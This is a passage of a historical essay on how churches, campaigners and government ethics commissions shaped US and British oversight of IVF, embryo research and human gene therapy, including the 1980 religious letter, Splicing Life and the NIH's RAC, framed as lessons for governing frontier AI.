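# What churches, ethics commissions and other moral critics have achieved in governing powerful technologies, and what they could do for frontier AI

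## Who the moral critics are, what they criticised, and how to tell whether they mattered

Since the 1940s, churches, government ethics commissions and individual campaigners have tried to influence how societies use technologies that create, alter or study human life. Few of these critics had worked on the technologies, and almost none could make law. They relied instead on moral authority, meaning that they expected a hearing because people saw them as speaking for the common good.

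Similar critics have now taken up artificial intelligence. Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on the subject on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). At the time, a few companies were building frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Reproductive medicine and genetics offer about eighty years of evidence on what such interventions can do.

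### The technologies, and why safety tests did not settle the arguments

Donor insemination is the oldest and simplest of the techniques. A doctor places sperm from a man other than the husband at the neck of the womb or just inside it. *Infertility* (Graham 2021), a chapter of a biography of the philosopher Mary Warnock, traces the method to New York in the mid-nineteenth century and to two British women doctors who took it up in the late 1930s and 1940s. Critics asked whether the procedure amounted to adultery, whether the child was legitimate, and what the birth certificate should say about the father. These objections had little to do with medical risk. In the 1940s the Archbishop of Canterbury set up a church commission of 13 people, including six doctors and two lawyers. According to TIME's *Breach of Marriage*, it approved insemination with the husband's sperm and rejected insemination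 with a donor's. The physical procedure is the same in both cases, so the commission could not have chosen between them by testing its safety.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg outside the body and placing the resulting embryo in a womb. The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe achieved the first IVF birth, in England in 1978. IVF raised the old questions about family and a new one about whether anyone may discard or study spare embryos, since the method tends to produce more than a couple will use. Doctors had a practical reason to want embryo research, meaning laboratory study of embryos not meant to be born, because only about a third of IVF treatments succeeded in the early years. Their opponents, prominently the Catholic Church, held that an embryo has a moral claim from conception, an objection that better success rates don't answer.

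Embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue of the body, sharpened the dispute because researchers usually destroy an embryo a few days old to get them. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, the sociologist Sarah Franklin (2019) treats IVF as the platform for cloning, stem cell research and embryo gene editing. If she is right, this partly explains why the same dispute about the status of the embryo returned with each new technique.

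Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining DNA from different sources, a process also called gene splicing. Public moral concern about it continued after safety fears had eased. In the 1970s biologists worried that dangerous microbes would escape from laboratories, and regulators wrote strict rules. By 1982 regulators had loosened those rules because the results of laboratory safety measures were reassuring. That year *Splicing Life*, a report by a US government ethics body called the President's Commission, still called for oversight of human uses because of the profound nature of the implications, "not … any immediate threat of harm".

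That commission's reasoning depended largely on whether a genetic change would be inherited. Somatic change alters body cells and affects only the treated patient, and the commission thought doctors could judge it much as they judge other new therapies. Heritable (germline) change alters eggs, sperm or early embryos and passes to descendants, so the commission wanted especially close scrutiny of it. The commission was also uneasy about enhancing healthy people, since it saw no firm line between treating a defect and improving on the normal. Clinical trials that show whether a gene therapy cures the patient can't settle whether one generation is entitled to choose for the next.

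Safety still mattered politically, and moral critics sometimes got what they wanted because of it. When President Clinton asked a later commission about human cloning in the 1990s, it recommended a moratorium on cloning to produce children, largely because the technique was unsafe, and said the question should be revisited after public debate. A ban based on safety is easier to agree on, but the case for it weakens as the technique improves.

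### Four kinds of critic

Churches have members, buildings, schools and hospitals, and in some countries an established role in public life. They can instruct believers and mobilise voters. They can also help write policy directly from inside the state, by sitting on joint commissions with parliament, vetting officials or running welfare services. Grzymala-Busse calls this institutional access in *Weapons of the Meek* (2016).

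Interfaith coalitions bring together religious bodies that disagree about much else. In 1980, three American religious organisations, one Protestant, one Jewish and one Catholic, wrote jointly to President Carter about genetic engineering. In 1983 a larger group signed a resolution, with signers ranging from Jerry Falwell of the conservative Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning magazine *Sojourners*. Such a broad list is persuasive mainly because politicians can't dismiss it as one party's view, but it can also hide how much the signers agreed on. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* counted some 60 Christian leaders asking Congress to prohibit heritable changes, while The Washington Post's *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes* (1983) counted about 75 signers and described a much broader ban on all human gene engineering, including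 cures.

The American activist Jeremy Rifkin, a lone campaigner, was behind the 1983 resolution. Lone campaigners have no congregation or public office. They rely on the press, the courts and other people's signatures, and they can move faster than a church.

Governments appoint ethics commissions to advise on moral questions in science and medicine. Brock notes in *Public Policy and Bioethics* (1995, later revised) that these commissions typically cannot enforce anything, so their effect depends on persuading legislators, judges and institutions. Their membership varies. Denmark's council, set up in 1988, has mostly lay members, whereas France's committee draws on scholars and professionals with high public prestige.

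A commission is only partly an external critic. Its members usually come from outside the laboratories, but the government it advises decides whether it exists, what it may discuss and often who sits on it. Britain's health department chose Warnock in 1982 to chair an inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research, and gave her terms of reference that were more or less settled. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, writes that the members were obliged not to consider abortion, although abortion law was closely related to their subject, and that it was pointless to recommend a law Parliament would never pass. In a starker American case, President George W. Bush asked a new council in 2001 to advise on stem cell research after he had already taken a formal position on it.

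### What moral authority rests on

The political scientist Grzymala-Busse gives the most precise account of moral authority, though only for churches. In this account, a church has moral authority when the public believes it represents the national interest, which is most likely where national and religious identity have fused over a long history. The signs of this authority are how prominent the church has been in public events, how far politicians of all parties defer to it, and how much people say they trust it in opinion polls.

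Churches can influence policy even where most people want them to stay out of politics. Grzymala-Busse scored church influence in 28 mainly Christian democracies on five subjects: abortion, divorce, education, same-sex marriage, and stem cells together with assisted reproduction. A country got one point for each subject on which churches had shaped public debate and another if they had shaped policy, for a maximum of ten. Ireland scored 8 and Italy 4, though both are nominally Catholic. Britain scored 1 and France 0. In every country in the study, a majority told pollsters that religious organisations should stay out of politics, from 51 per cent in the United States to 89 per cent in Portugal. The scores describe a particular period, and Irish voters have since legalised same-sex marriage (2015) and abortion (2018) by referendum.

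On this evidence, open alliances with political parties serve churches poorly. The party may lose, or win and fail to keep its promises, and the church comes to look like another lobby. Institutional access lasts longer and does less harm to the church's standing, partly because it is hidden from churchgoers who would object to it.

Ethics commissions have to find their authority elsewhere, and it is not obvious where. Warnock held that "there is no such thing as a moral expert". Brock similarly argues that in ethics the strength of an argument should count, not the rank of the person making it. But a government that appoints a commission usually wants the commission's conclusions to carry weight with people who will never read the arguments. Most commissions make do with their members' qualifications, a range of backgrounds and as much agreement as they can reach.

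### A test of influence

Four questions separate the effects that a moral critic can have.

1. Did the critics get the question asked? A government may open an inquiry, or a legislature hold a debate, that it would otherwise have skipped.
2. Did they change the wording of a rule? This leaves the best evidence, since historians can compare drafts with the final text.
3. Did they delay or stop a practice? A rule that forbids something nobody was about to do scores low here.
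4. Did they only make the practice more acceptable? Public scrutiny can reassure people, and the technology may then spread faster.

One intervention can produce several of these at once. Since 1990, British law has licensed research on human embryos up to 14 days and forbidden scientists to keep them in the laboratory any longer. Franklin calls this a social contract, in which research continues under close supervision backed by criminal penalties, and credits it with giving British science a stable footing. The law was a success for critics who wanted limits but a defeat for those who wanted no embryo research at all, possibly a worse one than if there had been no law.

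To tell whether the critics mattered, we also need to estimate what would probably have happened without them. Edwards wanted regulation of IVF to be at least considered more than ten years before Warnock's committee met, and a London symposium in 1972 raised the idea of registering donor births and practitioners. Some regulation was therefore likely in Britain whatever the bishops said, so any effect the critics had was probably on its timing or content. Comparing countries helps because the science was much the same everywhere while the critics and the rules differed, though countries also differ in courts, parties and medical systems.

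### Why influence is hard to prove

Political scientists who study lobbying have the same difficulty. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three methods. Researchers can trace a decision step by step, ask participants and observers who was influential, or measure how close the outcome came to what each group wanted. All three can mislead. Tracing suits a small number of well-documented cases, but it misses what happened in private, where most institutional access takes place. The people asked may repeat what everyone already believes about who is influential. Measuring closeness to the outcome doesn't distinguish a group that changed a decision from one that happened to agree with it. A group that appears to have lost may also have prevented an outcome it considered worse.

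Witnesses' motives can also skew their accounts. Campaigners tend to claim impact, officials like to say that nobody pushed them, and journalists simplify the story. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gene splicing*, for example, reported that Carter had created a commission in response to the 1980 letter. In fact Congress had already set up the commission, which took on the subject because of the letter and at the urging of the president's science adviser.

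Governments may consult moral critics to contain a dispute. Littoz-Monnet, in *Ethics as a tool of value denial in the EU's governance*, argues that European Union officials consult ethics experts to keep disputes about values away from the public. The EU's ethics group, which began in 1991, meets in private. Its members include theologians and philosophers, but they sit as experts and do not represent any church or civic organisation. Littoz-Monnet (2020), in *Researching Embryonic Stem Cells*, studies the fight over EU money for embryo research and concludes that involving the group let policymakers get around the conflict. If that is correct, a commission's advice can appear in the final policy because officials picked advisers who would help them pass it. The argument fits a body that works inside the EU's executive better than it fits Warnock's committee, whose report went to a Parliament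 that argued over it for years. But Warnock's committee was also meant to have a calming effect. In Hansard (1984), the record of British parliamentary debates, a minister quotes the report's foreword on the public's wish for "some barriers that are not to be crossed".

Praise is even weaker evidence, because an endorsement requires very little of the endorser. Three months after the encyclical on AI appeared, McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reported that it was gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. That support would be stronger evidence if a company or a legislature then did something it had been unwilling to do.

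### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1948 | The Archbishop of Canterbury condemns donor insemination and asks for it to be made a crime |
| 1958 | The British government appoints the Feversham committee on artificial insemination, which later advises against a criminal ban |
| 1974 | The US Congress creates its first national bioethics commission |
| 1978 | Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, is born in England |
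| 1980 | Protestant, Jewish and Catholic bodies write to President Carter about genetic engineering |
| 1982 | *Splicing Life* appears; Warnock's committee begins work in Britain |
| 1983 | American religious leaders sign a resolution against human genetic engineering |
| 1984 | Warnock's committee reports |
| 1990 | Parliament writes the 14-day rule into British law |
| 1991 | The European Union sets up its own ethics advisers |
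| 1997 | UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopts a declaration on the human genome and human rights |
| 1998 | American scientists isolate human embryonic stem cells |
| 2001 | President Bush limits federal money for embryonic stem cell research and appoints a new bioethics council |
| 2018 | A Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announces the birth of the first gene-edited babies |
| 2020 | The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft and IBM sign the Rome Call for AI Ethics |
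| 2026 | Pope Leo XIV publishes *Magnifica Humanitas*, on AI |

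## How religious protest produced the first US inquiry into human genetic engineering

Biologists raised the first alarm about gene splicing. One experiment planned in the early 1970s would have put SV40, a virus that causes cancer in mice and hamsters, into a bacterium closely related to one that lives in people. Nobody knew what would happen if the altered bacterium escaped and multiplied. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind would give bacteria new types of drug resistance, and the other would join genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange.

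In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with four American lawyers taking part and a large group of journalists watching. They proposed to lift the pause for most research and to match the precautions to the risk, with stricter physical barriers and organisms less able to survive outside the laboratory for riskier experiments. Berg had called for the meeting in his letter to discuss biological hazards, and the participants kept to that subject in their proposals and did not try to settle whether anyone should alter human genes.

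The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, already had a committee to take up these proposals, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which it had set up in October 1974. RAC's guidelines came out in June 1976. They bound only researchers with federal money, although other agencies adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978, but none passed. So the United States regulated gene splicing through an advisory committee inside the agency that paid for much of the research.

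Much of the public worried instead about redesigned humans. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, describes how people often took recombinant DNA as the arrival of what writers had imagined in the 1960s, though the researchers involved were not trying to redesign humans.

Both worries came up at once in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when Harvard planned a recombinant DNA laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci announced hearings and warned that scientists might produce an incurable disease or "even a monster". The city council asked for a pause in the riskier work, and the city appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. In January 1977 the board concluded that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council then passed an ordinance that applied the guidelines to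 companies as well as universities and created a Biohazards Committee to oversee them. By 1979 New York, Maryland and five towns had followed the Cambridge model.

The board is an encouraging early case of lay review, since people without technical training worked through a hard subject and reached a decision that both the city and the scientists could accept. But the ordinance dealt with safety, and there was still no official body to consider Vellucci's worry about monsters, which was at bottom about what scientists were trying to do.

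### The letter of June 1980

The inquiry that the churches prompted was the first in which a standing federal ethics commission took up the genetic engineering of human beings as a subject in its own right, held hearings on it and made recommendations. The federal government had looked at the subject before this. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a study for a House subcommittee, noted that the loudest critics were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and that the general public had not yet joined them in any concerted way. In 1978 a federal commission on research ethics published a 568-page study of new biomedical technologies, which Brian and Cook-Deegan (2017), in *What's the Use?*, call "barely coherent".

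On 16 June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that an inventor could patent a living bacterium engineered to break down oil. Four days later the general secretaries of three national religious bodies responded with a joint letter. They were Claire Randall of the National Council of Churches, Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum of the Synagogue Council of America and Bishop Thomas Kelly of the United States Catholic Conference. The President's Commission printed the full text as an appendix to *Splicing Life*. The letter reads more like a public statement than a message to Carter, since the three wrote that they "intend to request" action from him.

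The secretaries warned that living things reproduce, so no one may be able to recall one after its release, whereas a government can ban a harmful chemical such as DDT. They said that some people would always want to "correct" others by genetic means to fit their own vision of humanity, and would soon have the tools. They also argued that companies could not fairly be expected to drop the profit motive, so someone else had to set broader criteria for how new forms of life were used. They granted that the technology might cure diseases and clean up oil spills, and they did not ask for a ban or a pause.

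Their requests were mostly procedural. They wanted Carter to find a way for a broad range of people to consider the questions and advise the government on its role. They also wanted Congress to revise the patent laws and the United States to work with other governments on international guidelines. They promised that religious bodies would do more work of their own on the ethics. They based their requests on a claim that officials could check, that no government agency was exercising adequate oversight or seriously addressing the basic ethical questions.

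The President's Commission discussed the letter at its regular meeting in July 1980 and decided to survey the federal agencies and hold a hearing. The president's science adviser asked it to take the subject on, and in September it agreed, using a clause in its founding law that let it add topics to the ones Congress had assigned. Brian and Cook-Deegan write that Carter delegated the task to the Commission, but in the Commission's own account, the science adviser and the commissioners themselves took the initiative.

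The letter seems to have been decisive. Genetic engineering was not on the list of studies Congress had given the Commission, and its chairman, Morris Abram, told President Reagan and the leaders of Congress that the religious bodies' letter had prompted the work. The Commission did not take up every controversial subject. In May 1980 it had declined to study IVF, on the ground that another federal board had already reported on it.

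### What the Commission found

The survey found at least 15 agencies that were or might become involved in genetic engineering. None had the job of looking at the field as a whole, and several that might have been expected to deal with it were unprepared. An interagency committee set up in 1976 to coordinate them no longer provided any leadership. The Commission therefore called the churches' complaint about oversight "well founded". Two years later it thought the agencies had become more alert, "possibly because of the Commission's attention", but mainly to uses in farming, industry and drugs, and much less to the treatment of patients.

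The Commission disagreed with the letter about the technology itself. It found no ground for calling any current or planned form of genetic engineering intrinsically wrong or irreligious, and it did not see the "fundamental danger" the secretaries had warned of. It also considered what the popular charge that scientists were "playing God" could mean. It noted that prescribing eyeglasses also interferes with nature, and that plant breeders had been creating new forms of life for a very long time. The commissioners kept the phrase as a useful reminder that great power calls for great care, but they would not treat it as a reason to stop. They also doubted that stopping was possible, since researchers and money would probably move to other countries.

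The religious bodies' own scholars had made this conclusion easier to reach. The Commission asked each of the three organisations to appoint a theologian to explain the religious basis of its concern. They appointed a Jesuit, a Protestant professor of theology and a rabbi, Seymour Siegel, who was also a member of the Commission when it published the report. All three worried about particular uses of gene splicing, but none argued that the technique itself was against nature or God's purposes. They all said that people have a duty to use their powers for human benefit. On this view, abandoning a possible cure for hereditary disease would itself be a serious moral problem. The Commission concluded that churches and secular critics had essentially the same concerns in slightly different words, and then discussed those concerns in secular terms.

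Some critics therefore thought the inquiry had skipped the main question. A January 1983 commentary in The Christian Science Monitor complained that the discussion was about how to proceed and hardly at all about whether to. That is a fair description of the report, but it's less clear that the inquiry denied the churches anything they had asked for. In the 1980 letter they had asked what oversight was needed, which assumed that some of the work would continue.

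The Commission wanted a broader body to watch over the field. It thought RAC had been right to concentrate on accidents, but that someone now had to examine the intended uses. The new group should have a diverse membership, meet in public and draw on scientists without letting them dominate it. It should also be independent of agencies like the NIH, which had a conflict of interest because they paid for the research. At a minimum, it should have "action-forcing power", meaning that a department would have to publish the group's recommendations and then either adopt them or explain in print why not. One version was a Genetic Engineering Commission of 11 to 15 people from outside government, possibly with a majority of nonscientists.

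### From a report to a review process

The government created no such commission. The report's ideas were taken up instead by RAC, which needed a new role now that fears about laboratory work had eased. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, by Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi, is the fullest account of what happened next, and LeRoy Walters took part in the events. In April 1983 RAC agreed to help the NIH respond to *Splicing Life*. A working group recommended that RAC review the first proposals to put new genes into patients, and in April 1984 the NIH director, James Wyngaarden, told it to go ahead.

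That summer the NIH appointed 15 people to do the initial reviews: four laboratory scientists, three clinicians, three ethicists, three lawyers and two specialists in public policy. The group became the Human Gene Therapy Subcommittee in 1986. At least five of the 15 had worked on the Commission's report, *Splicing Life*, which is some of the best evidence that the report shaped the group. Alexander Capron had been the Commission's executive director and Arno Motulsky one of its members. Walters, the NIH researcher W. French Anderson and James Childress, a professor of religious studies, had all advised it. Religious bodies had helped create the demand for a review process, but the group's ethicists were academics and nobody in it represented a church or synagogue.

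The report helped turn RAC, an existing committee, from laboratory safety towards the treatment of patients. Some sources overstate the report's role. Brian and Cook-Deegan describe the report as the basis for RAC, but RAC was eight years old when it appeared. A later, more detailed paper, which Robert Cook-Deegan also co-wrote, gives the correct order of events.

Other events also added to the pressure for oversight. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried genetically modified cells on one patient in Israel and another in Italy, long before other scientists thought the method was ready. Representative Al Gore held three days of hearings on human genetic engineering in November 1982, the month the report came out, and he and other members of Congress wanted a separate federal body for the field. Gore also requested the study that became the Office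 of Technology Assessment's *Human Gene Therapy* (1984). The President's Commission closed in 1983, leaving no public body responsible for the subject. Some kind of review for gene therapy would probably have come without the churches' letter. Walters and colleagues think RAC's offer to review gene therapy forestalled a new regulatory agency, so the process that the churches indirectly helped to create may also have prevented a stronger one.

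The working group's main product was "Points to Consider", which set out what researchers had to address in any plan they submitted for human gene therapy. The first draft, in October 1984, was 13 pages long. By November the group had added the words "somatic cell" to the title to make clear that the document covered only changes that patients would not pass on, and the version published in 1985 excluded heritable changes from consideration "at present". The document became part of the NIH guidelines. Following it was a condition of NIH funding, but it was never a federal regulation, so a privately funded researcher could ignore it without breaking any law.

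The subcommittee examined proposals before the full committee voted on them. On 30 March 1990, for instance, Walters chaired the subcommittee in the morning and RAC met in the afternoon (NIH 1990). The NIH director made the final decision and, according to the October 1991 minutes, could accept the committee's recommendation, reject it or send it back (NIH 1991).

The system's first test was a proposal by the cancer surgeon Steven Rosenberg to put a marker gene into patients' immune cells so that his team could track them. Rosenberg recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that RAC's first vote in 1988 was split, and that Wyngaarden asked for another round because he wanted unanimity for such an experiment. After seeing more data, RAC approved the proposal in December by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. A lawsuit by Jeremy Rifkin delayed the trial by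 some months more, and Rosenberg's team treated the first patient on 22 May 1989. The marker gene was not itself meant to cure anyone. The first approved trial to use a gene as a treatment began in September 1990, when Anderson's team at the NIH treated a four-year-old girl with ADA deficiency, a severe inherited immune disorder.

Researchers soon wanted less review. The NIH minutes for May 1991 list an update on the ADA trial and a proposal under Anderson's name to remove the subcommittee from the process. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, became solely responsible for regulatory approval, and researchers could file their plans with it in confidence. RAC kept discussing novel trials in public until the NIH abolished it in 2019. By then, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*, an expert panel had advised limiting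 RAC to truly novel research because other regulators could handle the rest. For 35 years, though, Americans could watch a committee of scientists, lawyers and ethicists discuss experiments on human genes. The National Academies cite the view that gene transfer became the most heavily regulated kind of biomedical research.

### The call for a ban in 1983

On 8 June 1983, two months after RAC had agreed to respond to *Splicing Life*, Rifkin's organisation, the Foundation on Economic Trends, published a resolution by religious leaders. Its backers were more varied than those of the 1980 letter and included the heads of the Southern Baptist Convention, the Episcopal Church and the United Methodist Church. Time's *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering* remarked that such an ecumenical group had seldom spoken together in the United States. Senior figures from two of the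 three bodies behind the 1980 letter signed: James Armstrong, president of the National Council of Churches, and James Malone, vice president of the US Catholic Conference.

Sources disagree on the number of signers. Walters and colleagues count 57, made up of 51 religious leaders and theologians, five natural scientists and one social scientist. That is close to the figure in Christianity Today and well below the one in The Washington Post. The number of Catholic bishops also differs, with 22 in the Post and 23 in Time. The count by Walters and colleagues is probably the safest, since it comes from a study of the documents and sorts the signers into categories.

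The evidence on what the signers opposed is clearer, and it points to heritable changes only. The document's title refers to moral arguments against genetic engineering "of the Human Germline Cells", meaning heritable change. The passage the Post quoted, about altering the gene pool for all future generations, makes sense only for changes that people inherit. The Post's wider reading also conflicts with another paragraph of its own report, which describes a ban on altering the germ line. Rifkin may have encouraged the confusion. When asked to explain the resolution, he said that once doctors cured diabetes or sickle cell anaemia by changing a person's genes, there would be no logical place to stop, which is an argument against somatic treatment too.

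The signers were confused as well. Draper, the Southern Baptist president, told the Post that people should cure disease by conventional means and leave genes alone. Rabbi Wolfe Kelman, who headed the association of Conservative rabbis, would accept work that directly helped a living person. A spokesman for Falwell's Moral Majority had no objection to using gene engineering to eliminate Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system. Bishop John Allin of the Episcopal Church took the resolution as an invitation to a broad national discussion.

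Scientists and ethicists attacked the statement at once. Capron called it "misguided and irresponsible" and said it lumped together treatments that were close at hand with much more distant possibilities. The Nobel laureate David Baltimore generally agreed with the signers on technical grounds but would not accept an absolute prohibition, and asked whether they had thought about the children who would suffer from diseases that such work might prevent. Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon put the full text into the Congressional Record two days after its release and spoke in its favour. Congress passed no ban in the years that followed. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, Rifkin also proposed that the NIH prohibit any heritable transfer of genes between humans and other mammals. The NIH adopted no such rule, and mice carrying human genes became standard laboratory animals.

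### Why the question did better than the ban

The difference has more to do with what people asked for and whom they asked. Their status can't explain it, because the 1983 list was longer and politically broader.

In 1980 the President's Commission had a staff, a budget and the legal power to add subjects, so it could easily agree to study genetic engineering, and doing so committed the government to nothing. A prohibition would have needed a majority in both houses of Congress, which had failed to pass even a safety law for recombinant DNA when public alarm was at its height. Timing also mattered, because the Commission had closed by June 1983, and after that there might have been nobody to take up a second open question.

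A request for an inquiry also requires less agreement among its signers. The three secretaries could all say that nobody was overseeing the field without deciding which uses were wrong, and their theologians could later defend gene therapy without contradicting them. The 1983 signers had to agree on what to ban, and within a day they were giving a reporter different answers, so a legislator who wanted to act on their resolution could not have been sure which ban they wanted.

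Gene therapists also had something to gain from a review body, because public approval of each experiment protected them from the suspicion that Cline had brought on the field, whereas a ban gave scientists nothing in return. Walters and colleagues describe the "Points to Consider" as an effort to create a safe haven for somatic research. Several people who had disagreed about the resolution could still agree on an institution. Baltimore favoured a commission to monitor the science, and the Moral Majority's spokesman suggested a federal gene commission or something like it.

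The ban's supporters got some of what they wanted, since RAC refused for the time being to consider heritable changes. But it's hard to credit the resolution with this. The Commission had already singled out heritable change for especially close scrutiny in 1982, and Capron, who had bluntly dismissed the resolution, was one of the three people who drafted RAC's refusal. At most, the protest made the refusal more useful to the NIH, which wanted to reassure the public that gene therapy would not affect the next generation.

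The 1980 signers got an inquiry but did not control its conclusions. The Commission did not pursue their complaint about patents in its report because it thought it had no basis for judging patent questions. The body that resulted belonged to the NIH, although the Commission had wanted it to be independent of that agency. The churches seem to have been fairly content. In May 1986 the National Council of Churches (1986) adopted a policy statement that called genetic engineering one of the most significant scientific achievements in history, and discussed its promise for food and medicine alongside new problems for theology, commerce and the environment.

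## What made ethics commissions effective, and what they left out

The churches could prompt an inquiry in 1980 because Congress had recently created a commission with the staff and legal power to hold one. American ethics commissions mostly work the same way. A statute or presidential order sets the questions the commission must study and how long it has. The president or a cabinet secretary appoints about a dozen members from medicine, science, law, ethics and other fields, who keep their jobs and meet about once a month. Between meetings, a full-time staff gathers evidence, commissions papers from scholars and writes drafts. The members hear witnesses, argue over the drafts and publish a report with recommendations, which officials may accept, reject or ignore.

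Federal law requires these commissions to open their meetings and papers to the public (Schwartz 2017, *A Broader Bioethics*). Albert Jonsen, who sat on two commissions, described this as having to "do ethics in public". Capron (2017, *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*) thinks the rule improved their work, because people who speak on the record take more care to be accurate and clear.

### The National Commission and the duty to respond

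The first national body of this kind was the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which sat from 1974 to 1978. Congress created it after a whistleblower revealed in 1972 that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor African American men in Alabama. Its main job was to work out rules for research on people, including those who could not easily consent or refuse, such as children, prisoners and patients in mental institutions.

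The commission's founding law required the health secretary to answer its recommendations in writing within 180 days, and either accept them or explain publicly why not. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) concluded that without this requirement, the commission might not have been able to change federal rules. But the requirement could not make the department act. After the commission's 1978 report on research with people in mental institutions, officials proposed new regulations but never adopted them.

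The commission's best-known work, the Belmont Report of 1978, set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (helping people and avoiding harm to them) and justice. It did not ask for any particular regulation, and the local boards that review research plans could apply its principles to studies that no regulator had foreseen. Brian and Cook-Deegan call the report the touchstone of the federal rules, under which an independent board reviews each study and participants give informed consent. The commission strengthened this system, but Congress had already given the boards their role.

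Gray (1995), in *Bioethics Commissions*, gives the fullest account of how the commission worked. All the members served from beginning to end, except two who died. They elected their own chairman, the Harvard obstetrician Kenneth Ryan. Their first report, on research involving fetuses, was due within four months, and they were deeply divided over abortion. They met on Fridays and Saturdays, socialized on Friday nights, and got into the habit of taking one another's views seriously. They pushed out their first executive director, an NIH official, because the commission had to judge NIH-funded research.

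It also helped that Congress was waiting for the commission's report. Two senators had settled a dispute over fetal research by agreeing to suspend the research until the report came out, and former commission members and staff credit the report with getting the suspension lifted.

### What Gray measured

In 1993, Gray compared the National Commission with the President's Commission. Each had produced ten reports, so he could ask why the same group succeeded with some reports and not others. He searched databases for citations in court cases, medical journals, law reviews and the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules and notices. He also sent questionnaires to former members and staff. Six of the National Commission's nine surviving members replied, as did six of seven staff. Nine of 12 staff from the President's Commission replied, but only five of 18 members.

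Former insiders of the National Commission regarded four of its reports as successes: the Belmont Report and the reports on fetuses, children and review boards. They had mixed views of three others, including one on research in prisons, which several thought had changed policy, though they did not agree that the change was good. They considered the remaining three failures, including one on public access to research proposals and one on ethics in government health services.

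The third failure was the study of future technologies, the 568-page volume mentioned earlier, which had been Senator Walter Mondale's idea. The commission relied on a contractor who had little contact with its members and who questioned a panel of experts in successive rounds, a method several members distrusted. The commission itself wrote only the first ten pages. Eight of the 12 respondents said the study was going unused.

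Gray attributes the three reports' failure to a lack of champions for their topics. Officials had chosen the commission's members for their knowledge of research on human subjects, and neither the members nor the staff director cared much about the other topics Congress had added. None of the three reports bore directly on the regulations the commission was helping to write. So the first federal commission to be asked a broad question about where biology was heading treated it as secondary.

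The President's Commission produced one clear success, *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* (1983), about when patients, families and doctors may stop treatment or not start it. Gray counted five partial successes, including *Splicing Life*, and four reports with little effect.

| Measure in Gray's study | *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment* | *Splicing Life* |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in court cases | 36 | 0 |
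| Citations in the Federal Register | 5 | 11 |
| Citations in medical journal databases | just over 100 | 0 |
| Citations in law reviews | 71 | 15 |
| Respondents, out of 14, who called it very successful | 12 | 2 |
| Respondents, out of 14, who saw a critical effect on public policy | 12 | 3 |

Congress had not asked for the report on life-sustaining treatment. The commissioners took up the subject after their work on the legal definition of death showed them how much people worried about it. According to the President's Commission's *Summing Up* (1983), more than 1,000 people asked for drafts of the report before it came out. Judges and hospitals already had to make these decisions with little guidance. Three Supreme Court cases later cited the report. The commission also changed some of its own members' views. Capron recalls that some at first thought it always wrong for doctors to withdraw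 such care, but changed their minds as the discussion went on.

The low citation counts for *Splicing Life* understate its effect, because much of that effect came through RAC and did not depend on many people citing the report. Gray also warns that one official action can appear in the Federal Register several times, so the 11 citations there are hard to interpret. Former members and staff described the report as clear and careful, and saw its influence as mainly intellectual. Some thought its tone too "soothing".

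Commissions sometimes changed the law without arguing well. The definition of death that the commission recommended, which includes the loss of all brain function, became law in most states. Yet several of the commission's staff thought its reasoning was weak, and one told Gray that the executive director had largely suppressed dissent to avoid controversy.

### A duty that existed and did little

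Another President's Commission report, from June 1982, dealt with compensation for people injured in medical research. It recommended that the health department run a small experiment to test whether a compensation scheme was needed and would work. The National Academies later noted that nobody had run the experiment. Former staff told Gray that one reason was that the commission's recommendations did not carry a duty to respond like the one attached to the National Commission's.

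The Public Health Service Act required a federal agency to publish any recommendation the President's Commission made about its rules or policies within 60 days, and to invite comments. The agency then had 180 days to act or to publish an adequate statement of its reasons for refusing. The commission therefore already had the kind of "action-forcing power" that it proposed for a new genetic engineering body.

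Capron, who had run the commission's staff, confirms that the power existed and explains why it was weaker than it looked. Only Congress could act against an agency that missed the deadline, and once the commission closed, nobody was left to press for an answer. The two periods add up to about eight months. The commission closed on 31 March 1983, so it had at most a few weeks to contest a refusal on compensation, and the deadlines for everything it published in its last winter fell after that date. A Federal Register notice listed its reports and recommendations on 28 July 1983, almost four months after it closed.

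Gray says the scheme also failed because investigators had found few research injuries, medical researchers opposed it and no organised group outside the commission was asking for it. A duty to respond probably works best when the commission stays open long enough to read the reply and someone outside it wants the same thing. The National Commission's early reports met both conditions, but its later report on mental institutions did not.

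### What a survey of insiders cannot show

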